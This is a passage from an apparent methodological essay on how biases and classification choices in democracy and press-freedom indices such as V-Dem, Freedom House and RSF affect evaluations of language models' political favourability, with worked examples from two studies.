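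Using Polity as the neutral benchmark is also a problem. In *American Bias in Global Security Studies Data*, Colgan (2019) argues that Polity, a dataset on who won wars, and another on nuclear proliferation all contain questionable judgements that favour the United States. By bias he means that people from other countries would, on average, code the same facts differently. He also shows that the coding can change conclusions. When he recoded the data behind a study of whether oil wealth harms democracy, its results became doubtful.

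If Colgan is right, comparing Freedom House with Polity understates the slant, because it measures only the difference between the two. Suppose Freedom House scores US friends 8 points too high and Polity scores them 3 points too high. The comparison would show a slant of 5 points. If both scored them 8 points too high, it would show no slant.

Freedom House rates Saudi Arabia Not Free even though the country buys American weapons, and it has lowered the United States' own score, so its ratings don't simply follow American alliances. A bias of a few points towards governments friendly to the United States is harder to rule out, and it would matter most for countries near a cut-off.

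### Whose idea of democracy?

An index's definition of freedom can be slanted even if its raters are impartial. Giannone (2010), in *Political and ideological aspects in the measurement of democracy*, attributes a neoconservative bias to Freedom House and traces how its checklist changed over the years. In the 1980s, the checklist included freedom from gross socioeconomic inequality. The current questions cover property rights and equality of opportunity instead. That change could raise the score of a country with secure property rights and extreme inequality, even if conditions there stayed the same.

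American conservatives make the opposite complaint. The Hudson Institute's *Freedom House Turns Partisan* examines Freedom House's reports on five democracies and alleges a bias against their mainstream conservative parties, including the US Republicans and Poland's Law and Justice. It argues that Freedom House treats disputes over immigration, policing or abortion as human rights questions when voters should settle them. The essay comes from a conservative think tank and covers only five countries. But it shows that a claim of slant should specify a direction, since critics accuse Freedom House of leaning both ways.

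V-Dem faces a subtler version of this complaint. It began by measuring several varieties of democracy, but Wolff (2022), in *From the Varieties of Democracy to the defense of liberal democracy*, argues that it has since come to defend one of them, liberal democracy. Bonin, in *How political science learned to stop worrying and love liberal democracy*, reports that Wolff dates the shift to 2017. Bonin's review of 2,401 articles suggests that the wider field made a similar shift. Among the most-cited political science articles Bonin coded, 12 of the 16 published after 2015 took liberal democracy as given without examining what it means.

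In *Eine Beobachtung der Beobachtung der Demokratie*, Manow (2024) argues that concepts such as V-Dem's liberal democracy reflect current political conflicts as well as helping people observe them. If an elected government limits the power of a constitutional court, its opponents might call this an attack on democracy, while its supporters say that the majority is finally getting its way. An index that includes judicial checks in its definition of democracy already incorporates the opponents' view. That definition may well be the better one, but the score can't serve as neutral evidence in the dispute.

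V-Dem's best answer to the charge of slant is that it publishes electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian indices, along with the indicators behind them, so nobody has to use the liberal one. An evaluator who doubts that courts belong in the definition of democracy can use the electoral index, which leaves them out, and one who thinks equality should be included can use the egalitarian index. If the countries in the test keep roughly the same order whichever index is used, the dispute over definitions hardly affects the finding.

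V-Dem can also reply that a measure of democracy needs some definition of it. In a later essay, *The Science of Democracy and the limits of an uncompromisingly pluralist approach*, Wolff himself asks how anyone could start collecting data on democracy without at least a minimal definition. He is criticizing a different project there, one that aims to stay open to every idea of democracy while fighting authoritarianism, and he doubts that it can do both.

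### Would local experts give different scores?

Bush and Platas (2024), in *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, tested whether a rater's nationality affects how they rate a country. They chose Uganda because its government holds contested elections on unequal terms, which makes raters likely to disagree. In 2019 they invited 220 academics, journalists and policy specialists to rate the country on Freedom House's 25 questions, and 118 answered at least some of them.

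The Ugandans rated their country about 10.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than the foreigners did. The reported increase was 31 percent, which implies averages of roughly 44 and 34. The foreigners' score was on the border between Not Free and Partly Free, while the Ugandans' was well inside Partly Free. On civil liberties, where the Millennium Challenge Corporation's pass mark was 25, the foreigners gave 26 points and the Ugandans 34.

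Real Freedom House analysts would have debated their scores at a review meeting, so the survey may exaggerate the gap. The researchers also decided after collecting the data to exclude 31 people who couldn't name the speaker of Uganda's parliament. The foreigners were further left and more often academics than the other group, but the gap remained after adjusting for these differences. It was less consistently significant for political rights than for civil liberties.

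The survey can't show which group was right. Ugandans may go easy on their own country, or foreigners may be too harsh. The groups also had different ideas of what freedom requires. In one invented case, a man plans to vote for a party that is campaigning openly against government policy. Foreigners rated the freedom in this case at 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, while Ugandans rated it at 2.5. Because Ugandans were stricter about the invented case but more generous about their own country, a general difference in strictness can't explain the gap in the ratings of Uganda.

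Bush and Platas then looked at V-Dem's experts across 180 countries. V-Dem had asked each expert to give the country they mainly rate a single score from 0 to 100 for 2012.

| Comparison | Nationals minus non-nationals | Residents minus non-residents |
|---|---|---|
| All countries together | +6.9 | +13.4 |
| Within the same region | +1.9 (not significant) | +7.6 |
| Within the same country | −0.5 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |

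The first row is misleading on its own. V-Dem has more national raters in Europe, where many countries are democratic, and fewer in the Middle East. Nationals would therefore give higher scores on average even if all raters agreed about every country. The gap disappears in the last row, which compares people who rated the same country.

Results on the detailed questions are more mixed. Bush and Platas compared how nationals and non-nationals rated the same country on 71 indicators. Nationals were more favourable on 43, less favourable on 14, and no different on the other 14. They were more favourable on 11 of the 12 election indicators. On the six media indicators, the groups did not differ significantly on four, and nationals were more favourable on one and less favourable on the other. These counts don't measure the size of the differences, but they give evaluators less reason to worry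 about raters' nationality when testing an AI on press freedom than when testing it on elections.

The direction of the difference also depends on a country's wealth. Nationals of rich countries tended to score their own country higher than foreigners did, while nationals of poor countries tended to score theirs slightly lower. Relying on local experts everywhere could therefore favour rich countries, the opposite of what its advocates want.

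The study also supports the complaint about sources. Nationals relied more on archives, official data and personal experience, and less on international news and reports from international bodies. An index with few local raters will depend more on what foreign correspondents and international organisations cover.

V-Dem says about two-thirds of its country experts are nationals or residents of the country they rate, and using such coders is one of its best defences against slant. But local experts don't necessarily hold varied political views. If most of a country's political scientists oppose its government, five local professors may share that view as thoroughly as five foreigners would.

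### What counts as a free press

Freedom House used to publish a separate index, *Freedom of the Press*, which ended with the 2017 edition. It scored the legal, political and economic environment for the media from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). Lee Becker, Tudor Vlad and Nancy Nusser compared it with RSF's index in *An Evaluation of Press Freedom Indicators* (2007) and found that the two broadly agreed. Because Freedom House is American and RSF is French, it is unlikely that either organisation's own preferences determine most of the scores. The agreement is weaker evidence against a slant that both could share.

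The most likely source of any shared slant is how the indices define press freedom. On a liberal view, the state is the chief threat to the press, so a country does well if the government leaves journalists alone. On an egalitarian view, it also matters who owns the media and whether poor people or minorities can make their views heard. A country where two companies own nearly all the newspapers could count as free on the liberal view but not on the egalitarian one. In *Media Freedom Indexes in Democracies* (2016), Ewa Sapiezynska and Claudia Lagos used Poland and Chile to argue that the leading indices gave too little weight to egalitarian concerns.

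RSF's present method partly addresses this criticism, because economic conditions now make up a fifth of the score. The United States ranks 64th, so the ranking doesn't simply reward Western powers. But outsiders can't repeat Bush and Platas's test on RSF, because it doesn't publish respondents' individual answers and nationalities.

Critics who say that RSF undercounts Palestinian casualties may be right, but killings after the first 20 barely change the score RSF's formula produces. Any slant the index has on this conflict would therefore have to come mainly from the questionnaire.

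### India's objections

The most detailed government-backed critique comes from India. *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices* (2022), written by Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora for the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, examines Freedom House, V-Dem and the EIU. It argues that their scores rest on the opinions of a tiny group of unknown experts, and that their questions are subjective and hard to compare between countries. As evidence that the results are absurd, it points out that India's scores had fallen to around the level of the Emergency of 1975–77, when the government jailed opponents and censored newspapers.

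The dispute is partly about money, because the World Bank uses these indices in its governance indicators, which can affect how agencies rate a government's debt. Sanyal and Arora urged India to press the Bank to demand more transparency from the index makers, and they encouraged Indian think tanks to produce their own rankings.

The charge of secrecy fits V-Dem but not Freedom House, which names its analysts. The panels are indeed small, but the resulting random error should raise India's score as often as it lowers it. Such error could make a score jump around from year to year, but it can't by itself explain why several organisations with different raters all downgraded India. The explanation must include a real decline or an error that the raters share.

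The comparison with India's Emergency is a good objection, but it is stronger against V-Dem than against Freedom House. Freedom House's score for 1976 comes from Gastil and its score for 2022 from a review meeting, so it means little that the two are equal. V-Dem estimates all the years together, so its defenders have to argue either that India really had comparable problems in the two periods or that different strengths and weaknesses produced similar totals.

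Little and Meng's population-weighted index gives slight evidence of democratic decline without relying on anyone's opinion of the government, but they didn't design it for judging individual countries.

The indices don't agree on how serious India's problems are.

| Index | India's position | Edition or year |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | +9 on a scale from −10 to +10 | 2018 |
| EIU | Flawed democracy, 41st | *Democracy Index 2024* |
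| Freedom House | Partly Free, 63 out of 100 | 2025 edition |
| V-Dem | Electoral autocracy | 2025 report |
| RSF | 151st of 180 | 2025 edition |

Polity's figure is older than the others, and RSF measures only the press. But EIU still classifies India as a kind of democracy, while V-Dem classifies it as an autocracy. An evaluator who reports only that a model "was too favourable to an autocracy" in its answers about India has adopted V-Dem's classification without telling the reader.

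The Guardian reported in June 2023 that Indian officials were privately working to improve the country's position in the EIU index while the government publicly dismissed such rankings. In March 2024, Al Jazeera reported that an Indian think tank was preparing a democracy index with the government's encouragement. In June 2024, the ruling party lost its parliamentary majority and had to rely on coalition partners. Critics could cite this as proof that Indian elections are real. V-Dem still labeled India an electoral autocracy, which is consistent with its method because a ruling party can lose seats in an electoral autocracy.

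Other governments have objected for decades. According to Bush's *Should we trust democracy ratings?*, Portugal was lobbying Freedom House for a better score for the Azores as early as 1974. In 2021, China published a white paper presenting its own system as a democracy that works. Such objections are weak evidence, because a government with a bad score would complain whether or not the score was fair. They are still worth reading for specific claims that an evaluator can check.

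### When the index and the model lean the same way

Some of the text a language model learns from repeats the indices or draws on the same sources. Bush found that leading American newspapers cited Freedom House's ratings more often than any other democracy ratings, and that US politicians had used its scores in foreign policy debates since the 1970s. A model trained on those articles and speeches could learn Freedom House's assessment of a country even if the ratings dataset was not in its training data.

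Any shared error can make an accurate model look wrong, but a slant also makes it look partisan. If an index scores a US ally 6 points too high and a US rival 6 points too low, a model that scores both correctly will seem to favour US rivals, while a model with the index's slant will seem unbiased.

Correlations can mislead in the same way. Take a group of countries whose true scores have a variance of 64. Let the slant add a variance of 36 that has nothing to do with the true scores, and let the index and each model have separate random errors with a variance of 25. One model shares the slant and the other doesn't. For the slanted model, the correlation with the index is

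(64 + 36) ÷ (64 + 36 + 25) = 0.80.

For the neutral model, it is

64 ÷ √(125 × 89) = 0.61,

where 125 is the total variance of the index and 89 that of the neutral model.

| Model | Correlation with the index | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the index's slant | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Has no slant | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The evaluator sees only the first column and would pick the worse model. Adding more countries of the same kind would make the wrong answer look more certain.

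Agreement between independent indices is a point in their favor. Graziano and Quaranta's *Studying democracy in Europe* found high correlations among the main indices for European democracies, apart from Polity. Careless rating or one publisher's bias is therefore unlikely to explain most scores. But if Freedom House, V-Dem and EIU all rely on similar reports and similar ideas of democracy, they can agree on a slanted score. Agreement between an index and a model has the same weakness.

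An evaluator can check whether a model's disagreements with an index correlate with how close countries are to the United States, measured for example by UN votes. A correlation means that at least one of the two is probably slanted, but doesn't show which. If there is no correlation, both may be neutral or equally slanted. Telling these possibilities apart requires outside evidence, such as court records, election results or the judgments of local experts with differing views of the government.

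## Turning index scores into country categories

Many evaluators sort countries into classes such as "electoral autocracy" or "Not Free" and compare the classes instead of using the index scores directly. This is simpler to calculate and explain. But a class doesn't show how close a country is to the cut-off, where a small error in its score can move it into a different class.

### V-Dem's four classes

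*Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) sets out the rules behind V-Dem's four regime categories. The rules use indicators scored from 0 to 4 and indices scored from 0 to 1.

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Meets the rule for electoral democracy, scores above 3 on transparent law enforcement and on access to justice for men and for women, and above 0.8 on the liberal component |
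| Electoral democracy | Scores above 2 on multiparty elections, above 2 on free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index |
| Electoral autocracy | Fails the rule for electoral democracy, but scores above 1 on multiparty elections for both the chief executive and the legislature |
| Closed autocracy | Fails the rule for electoral autocracy too |

A country has to pass every test for its class, although within an index, strengths in one area can partly make up for weaknesses in another. Poland dropped out of the liberal democracy class in 2013 because its score for transparent law enforcement fell below 3. The two election indicators are already among the 41 that feed the Electoral Democracy Index, but Lührmann and colleagues also test them separately so that a country with sham elections can't pass on the strength of its other scores.

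The researchers admit that the cut-offs are arbitrary. They also changed the rules after seeing the results. An earlier version had no separate tests for law enforcement and access to justice, and it classified Hungary as a liberal democracy in 2016. The researchers thought the country's respect for liberal principles was dubious, so they added the tests, which reclassified it as an electoral democracy for that year. The new rules are probably better, but an evaluator can't cite Hungary's category as independent evidence that its courts and laws fell short in 2016, because the researchers chose the rules partly to get that result.

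V-Dem's uncertainty intervals make it possible to flag doubtful cases. If a country's 68 percent interval on any of the tests crosses the cut-off, the country goes into an "upper bound" or "lower bound" version of its class. Macedonia scored 0.53 on the Electoral Democracy Index in 2016, with an interval that started at 0.48, so Lührmann and colleagues called it an electoral democracy at the lower bound. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance that Macedonia's true score was above 0.5 is

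Φ((0.53 − 0.50) ÷ 0.05) = Φ(0.6), or about 0.73.

An evaluator who labelled Macedonia a democracy without comment would have hidden a roughly one-in-four chance that the label was wrong.

For 2025, V-Dem counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but its *Democracy Report 2026* places 13 of the democracies and 8 of the autocracies in a "grey zone". The true number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95. Kenya, Nigeria and Mongolia are on the democratic side of the zone, and Mexico and Indonesia are on the autocratic side. The dataset marks grey-zone countries in a separate variable, v2x_regime_amb, which an evaluator can use to repeat an analysis without them.

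### Freedom House's three classes

Freedom House decides whether to rate a country Free using two separate totals, up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties, rather than their sum out of 100. The two totals count equally. Under its methodology, each total falls into one of seven bands, and the combination of bands determines the country's category.

| Political rights | Free if civil liberties are at least | Not Free if civil liberties are at most |
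|---|---|---|
| 36–40 | 26 | never |
| 30–35 | 35 | never |
| 24–29 | 44 | never |
| 18–23 | 53 | 7 |
| 12–17 | never | 16 |
| 6–11 | never | 25 |
| 0–5 | never | 34 |

Countries that fall between Free and Not Free are Partly Free. Two countries with the same total score can be in different classes. Freedom House's *Hungary* page gives the country 24 points for political rights and 41 for civil liberties in the 2026 edition. Its total is 65, and it is Partly Free. A country with 30 and 35 points would also have 65, but it would be Free. To be Free, Hungary would need 44 points for civil liberties, three more than it has. If it lost one point for political rights, it would need 53 for civil liberties.

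An evaluator who wants only two groups has to decide where to put Partly Free countries. Researchers have not settled this. Lührmann and colleagues cite a review by Matthijs Bogaards, who found at least 14 different ways of using Freedom House's ratings to identify democracies. They also compared the ratings with their own V-Dem classes for 1973 to 2016. The two matched in 88.8 percent of cases when only Free countries counted as democracies, and in 75.5 percent when Partly Free countries counted too. The narrower rule is therefore the better match for an evaluator who wants to swap one index for the other.

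Freedom House also keeps a list of electoral democracies. To qualify, a country needs at least 7 of the 12 points for elections, 20 points for political rights overall and 30 points for civil liberties. The list has 106 countries for 2025, according to Democracy Without Borders, while only 88 countries are rated Free. An evaluator who writes "democracies, according to Freedom House" could mean either group.

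### Hungary and the United States

Hungary and the United States are both close to category boundaries, but different ones. V-Dem classes Hungary as an electoral autocracy for 2025. Freedom House has rated it Partly Free since it lost its Free status in 2018. If an evaluator sorts countries into democracies and autocracies, Hungary is an autocracy under V-Dem's rules, but using Freedom House's ratings requires the evaluator to decide how to classify Partly Free countries.

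The United States has just moved from liberal to electoral democracy. Its score of 0.74 on the Electoral Democracy Index is well above 0.5, but the liberal component implied by its scores is also about 0.74, below the 0.8 required of a liberal democracy. According to the legal site Verfassungsblog, the country still has free and fair elections but has lost its strong checks on the executive. Freedom House lowered the American score for 2025 by three points, to 81, but still rates the country Free because a Partly Free country can have at most 77 points.

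The American downgrade makes no difference to an evaluation that divides countries into democracies and non-democracies, since the country's old and new classes are both democratic. It would matter in a test that compares liberal democracies with all other countries.

### A test of 197 leaders

Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, used V-Dem's classes to test whether language models favor democratic leaders. For each of 197 states, they identified the person with the most executive power as of April 2025 and asked eight models 39 questions about that person, in English and in Mandarin. The questions came from opinion surveys and covered general approval (four questions), policies such as healthcare (ten), traits such as honesty (seventeen), feelings such as hope or fear (four), and the country's future (four).

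The models had to choose one of four answers, from "strongly disapprove" (1) to "strongly approve" (4). The researchers converted each answer x to

s = (x − 2.5) ÷ 1.5,

which gives −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1. A leader's favourability score is the average over the 39 questions. Two of the questions are about anger and fear, where agreement is unfavourable, so the answers have to be reversed before averaging. The researchers don't mention doing this, although their code is public and a reader could check. Unreversed answers would probably make the models look kinder to authoritarian leaders than they are.

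The researchers merged V-Dem's two kinds of autocracy into an authoritarian group and its two kinds of democracy into a democratic one. These are the group averages for four of the models:

| Model | English: authoritarian | English: democratic | Gap | Mandarin: authoritarian | Mandarin: democratic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
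| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

All eight models scored democratic leaders higher in both languages, but the gaps are modest. One step from "disapprove" to "approve" is worth 0.67, so GPT-4o's gap in English is less than a quarter of a step. Whether a gap counts as bias depends on whether the evaluator expects equal treatment or accuracy.

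All eight models were more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin, as Piedrahita and colleagues conclude, but six were also more favourable to democratic leaders. Gemini's average scores rose by about 0.20 for both groups, so it became more favourable to leaders in general and the gap between the two groups hardly changed. DeepSeek fits the paper's conclusion better, since its scores rose only for authoritarian leaders. The gap shrank in Mandarin for six of the models and grew slightly for Gemini and Grok 3 Beta.

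The results for Grok and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are less certain because those models often gave no valid answer. Grok failed to give one for 68.5 percent of the questions in Mandarin, and Claude failed to for about a third of the questions in each language.

The researchers also report the Wasserstein distance between the two groups, which measures how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other's. It can reveal differences that averages hide. If two authoritarian leaders score −0.3 and 0.3 and two democratic leaders both score 0, the averages are equal but the distance is 0.3. In this study, the distance adds little to the difference in averages. GPT-4o's distance in English is 0.157 and the difference between its averages is 0.151. For Llama 4 Maverick, both figures are 0.149. The distance is never smaller than the difference in averages, and when the two are this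 close, one group's scores are mostly higher than the other's.

### What two groups can hide

By the study's published list, the authoritarian group has 57 leaders of electoral autocracies and 29 of closed ones, and the democratic group has 59 leaders of electoral democracies and 29 of liberal ones. Viktor Orbán of Hungary is therefore in the same group as Kim Jong Un. Suppose two models gave these average scores:

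| | Liberal democracies | Electoral democracies | Electoral autocracies | Closed autocracies | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.13 |

Model A distinguishes democracies from autocracies, but Model B treats electoral democracies and electoral autocracies the same. Model B shows a gap between the two groups only because it treats the freest countries more favorably and the most repressive less favorably. An evaluator who reports only the gap would describe both models the same way. Reporting the four class averages requires no extra classification, because the evaluator already needs the four classes to form the two groups.

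### Moving a country from one group to the other

With the classes in dispute, a reader might worry that a few wrong labels produced the finding. The evaluator can calculate how much they matter. If k leaders with an average score of m leave a group of n leaders whose average is μ, the group's new average is

(nμ − km) ÷ (n − k).

For a group that gains them, both minus signs become plus signs.

GPT-4o's unrounded averages in English are −0.0284 for 86 authoritarian leaders and 0.1225 for 88 democratic ones, a gap of 0.151. Suppose V-Dem was wrong about five of the autocracies, and their leaders each score 0.10. The new averages are

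authoritarian: (86 × −0.0284 − 5 × 0.10) ÷ 81 = −0.036

democratic: (88 × 0.1225 + 5 × 0.10) ÷ 93 = 0.121.

The gap grows to about 0.158 because these five leaders had scores typical of the democratic group, which raised the authoritarian average. If they each scored −0.10 instead, the gap would shrink to 0.135. Neither change would alter the conclusion.

With the same averages but only five countries in each group, as in the Oversight Board's design, relabeling a single country would affect the result much more than in a larger study.

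| Design | Leaders moved to the democratic group | Their score | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174 leaders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.151 | 0.158 |
| 174 leaders | 5 | −0.10 | 0.151 | 0.135 |
| 10 leaders | 1 | 0.10 | 0.151 | 0.179 |
| 10 leaders | 1 | −0.10 | 0.151 | 0.096 |

One disputed label could remove more than a third of the gap in the ten-country design. In a study that small, the evaluator should either leave out borderline countries or defend each label.

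Even in a large sample, reclassifying a few leaders can matter when the gap between groups is small. Ministral-8B's gap in Mandarin is 0.038. If five leaders who score 0.10 moved from the authoritarian group to the democratic one, the gap would drop to 0.015, because their score is far below both averages. The paper's claim that models distinguish less between the groups in Mandarin would still hold, but a claim that Ministral still scores democratic leaders higher in Mandarin would have weak support.

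Borderline cases also matter more if the evaluator weights countries by population. By V-Dem's count, about 6 billion people live in autocracies, almost a quarter of them in India. India's label, on which the publishers disagree, would then influence the result more than dozens of other labels combined.

The calculation above assumes that the wrong labels are isolated mistakes. If the index and the model shared a slant, the gap would be distorted more, because every wrong label would shift it in the same direction.

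### Labels from another year

V-Dem publishes each year's classes the following March, so the newest classes available in April 2025 were for 2024. The study's table lists Donald Trump as the leader of a liberal democracy, but that class is for Joe Biden's last full year in office. V-Dem classified the United States as an "electoral democracy" for 2025, the first year of Trump's second term.

According to OpenAI, GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so its answers about Trump could draw on his first term and his time out of office, but not on his second term. The results about Trump combine a question about the president of 2025 with a label from 2024 and knowledge from 2023. Mark Carney became prime minister of Canada in March 2025, so GPT-4o couldn't have based its answers about him on anything he had done in the job.

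Leaders also change while a study is under way. The list has Olaf Scholz as Germany's leader, but Friedrich Merz had replaced him by 17 May 2025, when the researchers queried GPT-4o.

Most of these mismatches are harmless, because a new leader rarely changes a country's class within months. Germany, for example, was a democracy under both Scholz and Merz. Old labels are least reliable for countries in the middle of the scale. According to Freedom House, more than 85 percent of the countries rated Free in 2005 were still Free in 2025, but fewer than half of those rated Partly Free had kept that rating.

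When the conference version of the paper appeared in March 2026, V-Dem was publishing classes for 2025, and at least three of the study's labels no longer matched them. The study labels Guyana and Mongolia autocracies and Mexico a democracy, while the new report classes Guyana and Mongolia as democracies and Mexico as an autocracy. All three are in the grey zone, so the changes may reflect small movements in the scores or V-Dem's yearly recalculation of them. Freedom House rates Guyana Free, so the two indices also disagreed about Guyana when V-Dem classed it as an autocracy.

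Hungary's current classes from V-Dem and Freedom House have the same limitation, because both describe 2025, before the April 2026 parliamentary election. An evaluator who asks a model about Hungary's government in December 2026 should state that these classes predate the election.

A country's label can also be wrong for the leader named in the question. For Bosnia and Herzegovina, the study lists Christian Schmidt, a German politician who oversees the peace agreement there as the international High Representative. Bosnians didn't elect him, but the study counts him as a democratic leader because V-Dem classes Bosnia as an electoral democracy. For Bangladesh, the study lists the ceremonial president, although Muhammad Yunus was leading the interim government.

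### Countries without a label

The study's published list has 196 leaders, one fewer than the 197 states in the text. No Palestinian leader is on it, although the researchers say they included both UN observer states, the Vatican and Palestine. Twenty-two leaders aren't assigned a class because V-Dem doesn't cover their countries. Most of these countries are microstates such as Andorra, Tuvalu and Saint Lucia, but they also include the Bahamas, Belize and Brunei.

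Piedrahita and colleagues don't explain what they did with these 22, but their refusal figures suggest that they left them out. About 49 percent of Claude's refusals concerned authoritarian leaders, which is the share expected if Claude refused equally often for 86 authoritarian and 88 democratic leaders. If the 22 had been in the democratic group, the expected share would be 44 percent.

Leaving these countries out is defensible but not neutral, because Freedom House rates nearly all of them Free. Suppose an evaluator used Freedom House's classes to add 20 of their leaders to the democratic group, and GPT-4o gave those leaders an average score of 0 because it knew little about them. The democratic average would fall from 0.12 to 0.10 and the gap from 0.151 to 0.128. That is a bigger change than relabelling five disputed countries produced, so evaluators should list the missing countries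 and report how they handled them.

### Classing historical figures

Another part of the study, in which the models named role models for 222 nationalities, used V-Dem's classes less directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, identified which names were political figures. It then received V-Dem's regime data for the years when each figure was active, picked the matching country and the most common class in that period, and labelled the person democratic or authoritarian. It had to judge people in government by criteria close to V-Dem's own, such as free elections and the right to vote, and opponents or activists by their philosophy.

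On average, the judge labelled 36 percent of the political figures authoritarian when the models answered in English and 42 percent when they answered in Mandarin. As a share of all the role models, including scientists and athletes, that is about 14 percent in English and 19 percent in Mandarin. The leaders it labelled authoritarian included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad.

This is partly because some countries under authoritarian rule have had few democratic leaders to name. Across all countries under authoritarian rule, 67 percent of the political role models were authoritarian. The wording of the prompt also matters. In a smaller test with 20 countries, the researchers defined a role model as a positive example, and DeepSeek's authoritarian share in English fell from 33 to 19 percent. When they asked for famous people instead, it rose to 69 percent. Some models apparently took "role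 model" to mean someone important. But the definition didn't help with Llama 4 Maverick in Mandarin, whose share went from 64 to 67 percent.

V-Dem's rules can also give surprising labels for the past. Because most American women couldn't vote, Lührmann and colleagues class the United States as an electoral autocracy from 1900 to 1919. A judge who followed the instructions strictly would have to label Theodore Roosevelt authoritarian, along with most European leaders of his time. The label is consistent with a definition of democracy that includes universal suffrage, but readers of a headline about models favoring authoritarian leaders are unlikely to expect that group to include Roosevelt.

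To check the judge, the researchers had three other language models label a tenth of the data, and these mostly agreed with the judge (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.8). Two people also reviewed the judge's labels for 100 figures, and each marked four as wrong. But they saw the labels before giving their own opinion, which makes agreement more likely. A stricter check would hide the labels and focus on figures from countries near V-Dem's cut-offs, since a random sample contains many easy cases.

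## Scoring a model's answers against an index

An index used as an answer key has to be accurate to a single point, unlike one used only to sort countries into groups, because the evaluator counts every difference between the model's score and the index's as the model's mistake. But a difference can also come from the index, or from the way the evaluator converted the model's answers into a score.

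### Six models answer RSF's questionnaire

Loaiza and colleagues asked six models the 117 questions and sub-questions in RSF's 2024 questionnaire about each of 180 countries, or 21,060 questions per model. They named the country in each question (for example, whether broadcast licensing in Cameroon is transparent) and told the model to reply with only the letter of its answer. Using the questionnaire is fairer than asking a model to rate a country out of 100, because the models faced the same questions as RSF's specialists.

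The best option earns 100 points, the worst earns 0, and the others are evenly spaced, so one step on a five-option question is worth 25 points. Loaiza and colleagues averaged the points within RSF's five categories, following RSF's method, and subtracted RSF's published score:

misalignment = model's score − RSF score.

They then fitted a straight line to see whether the misalignment depends on how free RSF considers the country:

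misalignment = α + β × RSF score.

| Model | Home country | Countries scored below RSF | Average misalignment | Slope β | Slope β, open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | United States | 97% | −16.84 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 | United States | 96% | −16.75 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | China | 93% | −16.04 | −0.36 | −0.21 |
| Falcon-180B | United Arab Emirates | 89% | −16.60 | −0.67 | −0.28 |
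| Mistral Large | France | 87% | −11.85 | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| DeepSeek | China | 71% | −5.58 | −0.18 | −0.22 |

The abstract gives the share of countries that the models scored lower than RSF did as 71 to 93 percent, but the results section reports higher figures for ChatGPT and Gemini.

With all six models together and one score per country, the slope is −0.251. If RSF scores one country at 30 and another at 80, the models mark the freer country down by about 12.5 points more. Loaiza and colleagues call it a paradox that the models are harshest on the countries with the freest press. They suggest that the models' training text makes free countries look worse than they are, because journalists there publish a lot of criticism of their own governments and media, while authoritarian governments suppress such criticism. They don't test this explanation.

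The horizontal axis in the paper's regressions must be the RSF score, as in its equation, and the "LLM Scores" label in the table of slopes is wrong. The distinction matters because the two variables can give slopes with opposite signs. A regression line always passes through the averages of both variables, so the average of x can be calculated from each model's published line and average misalignment. ChatGPT's line, −6.022 − 0.192x, reaches its average misalignment of −16.84 at x = 56.3. DeepSeek's line, 4.445 − 0.177x, reaches its average of −5.58 at x = 56.6. The other four models also give values between 56 and 57. If x were each model's own score, these values would differ by as much as the models' averages do, which is about 11 points between ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

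### How the answer format affects the score

ChatGPT's average misalignment of −16.84 is about two-thirds of one step on a five-option question. If ChatGPT tended to choose "Yes, somewhat" where RSF's specialists choose "Yes, completely", that could produce much of the gap without any disagreement about the facts. Human experts also differ in how strictly they rate, so V-Dem uses a measurement model to estimate each expert's strictness. Loaiza and colleagues had no such correction for the language models.

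The way a model uses the scale can also change the slope. Suppose a model avoids the extreme options and answers 25 where the specialists answer 0, and 75 where they answer 100. Its score is then 25 + 0.5 × the RSF score, and the slope of the misalignment is −0.5. The model would appear harsh on free countries and lenient on repressive ones, although it agreed with the specialists about which countries were free and which were repressive.

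In the multiple-choice version, Falcon's fitted line gives about 28 points to a country that RSF scores at 20 and about 47 to one that RSF scores at 80. With open-ended answers, the same two countries get about 19 and 62. RSF's scores were identical in both versions, so the change must come from the answer format. DeepSeek's average misalignment also depends on the format. Its open-ended line implies a gap of about −13 points, more than twice the multiple-choice gap.

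One of the answer options may add to the problem. The sample question in the paper's appendix offers "No opinion" as the third of five choices, and the third choice earns 50 points under the scoring rule. If a model matched RSF exactly on four-fifths of the questions and had no opinion on the rest, its score would be

0.8 × RSF score + 0.2 × 50,

which gives a slope of −0.2. Loaiza and colleagues don't report how often each model chose this option. An evaluator who repeats the study should count these answers separately, since a model that admits it doesn't know something has not rated the country as average.

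The researchers also left out RSF's count of abuses against journalists, which makes up a third of the safety score. They expected that including it would lower the models' scores further. It would for dangerous countries, but a country with no recorded abuses gets the full 100 points for this part. If a model's answers gave such a country 70 for safety, including the count would raise that to (2 × 70 + 100) ÷ 3 = 80 and add 2 points to the total. Leaving it out therefore makes the models look slightly too harsh on these countries. The effect is probably small, as the researchers got similar results when they dropped the safety category.

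### How errors in the answer key create a slope

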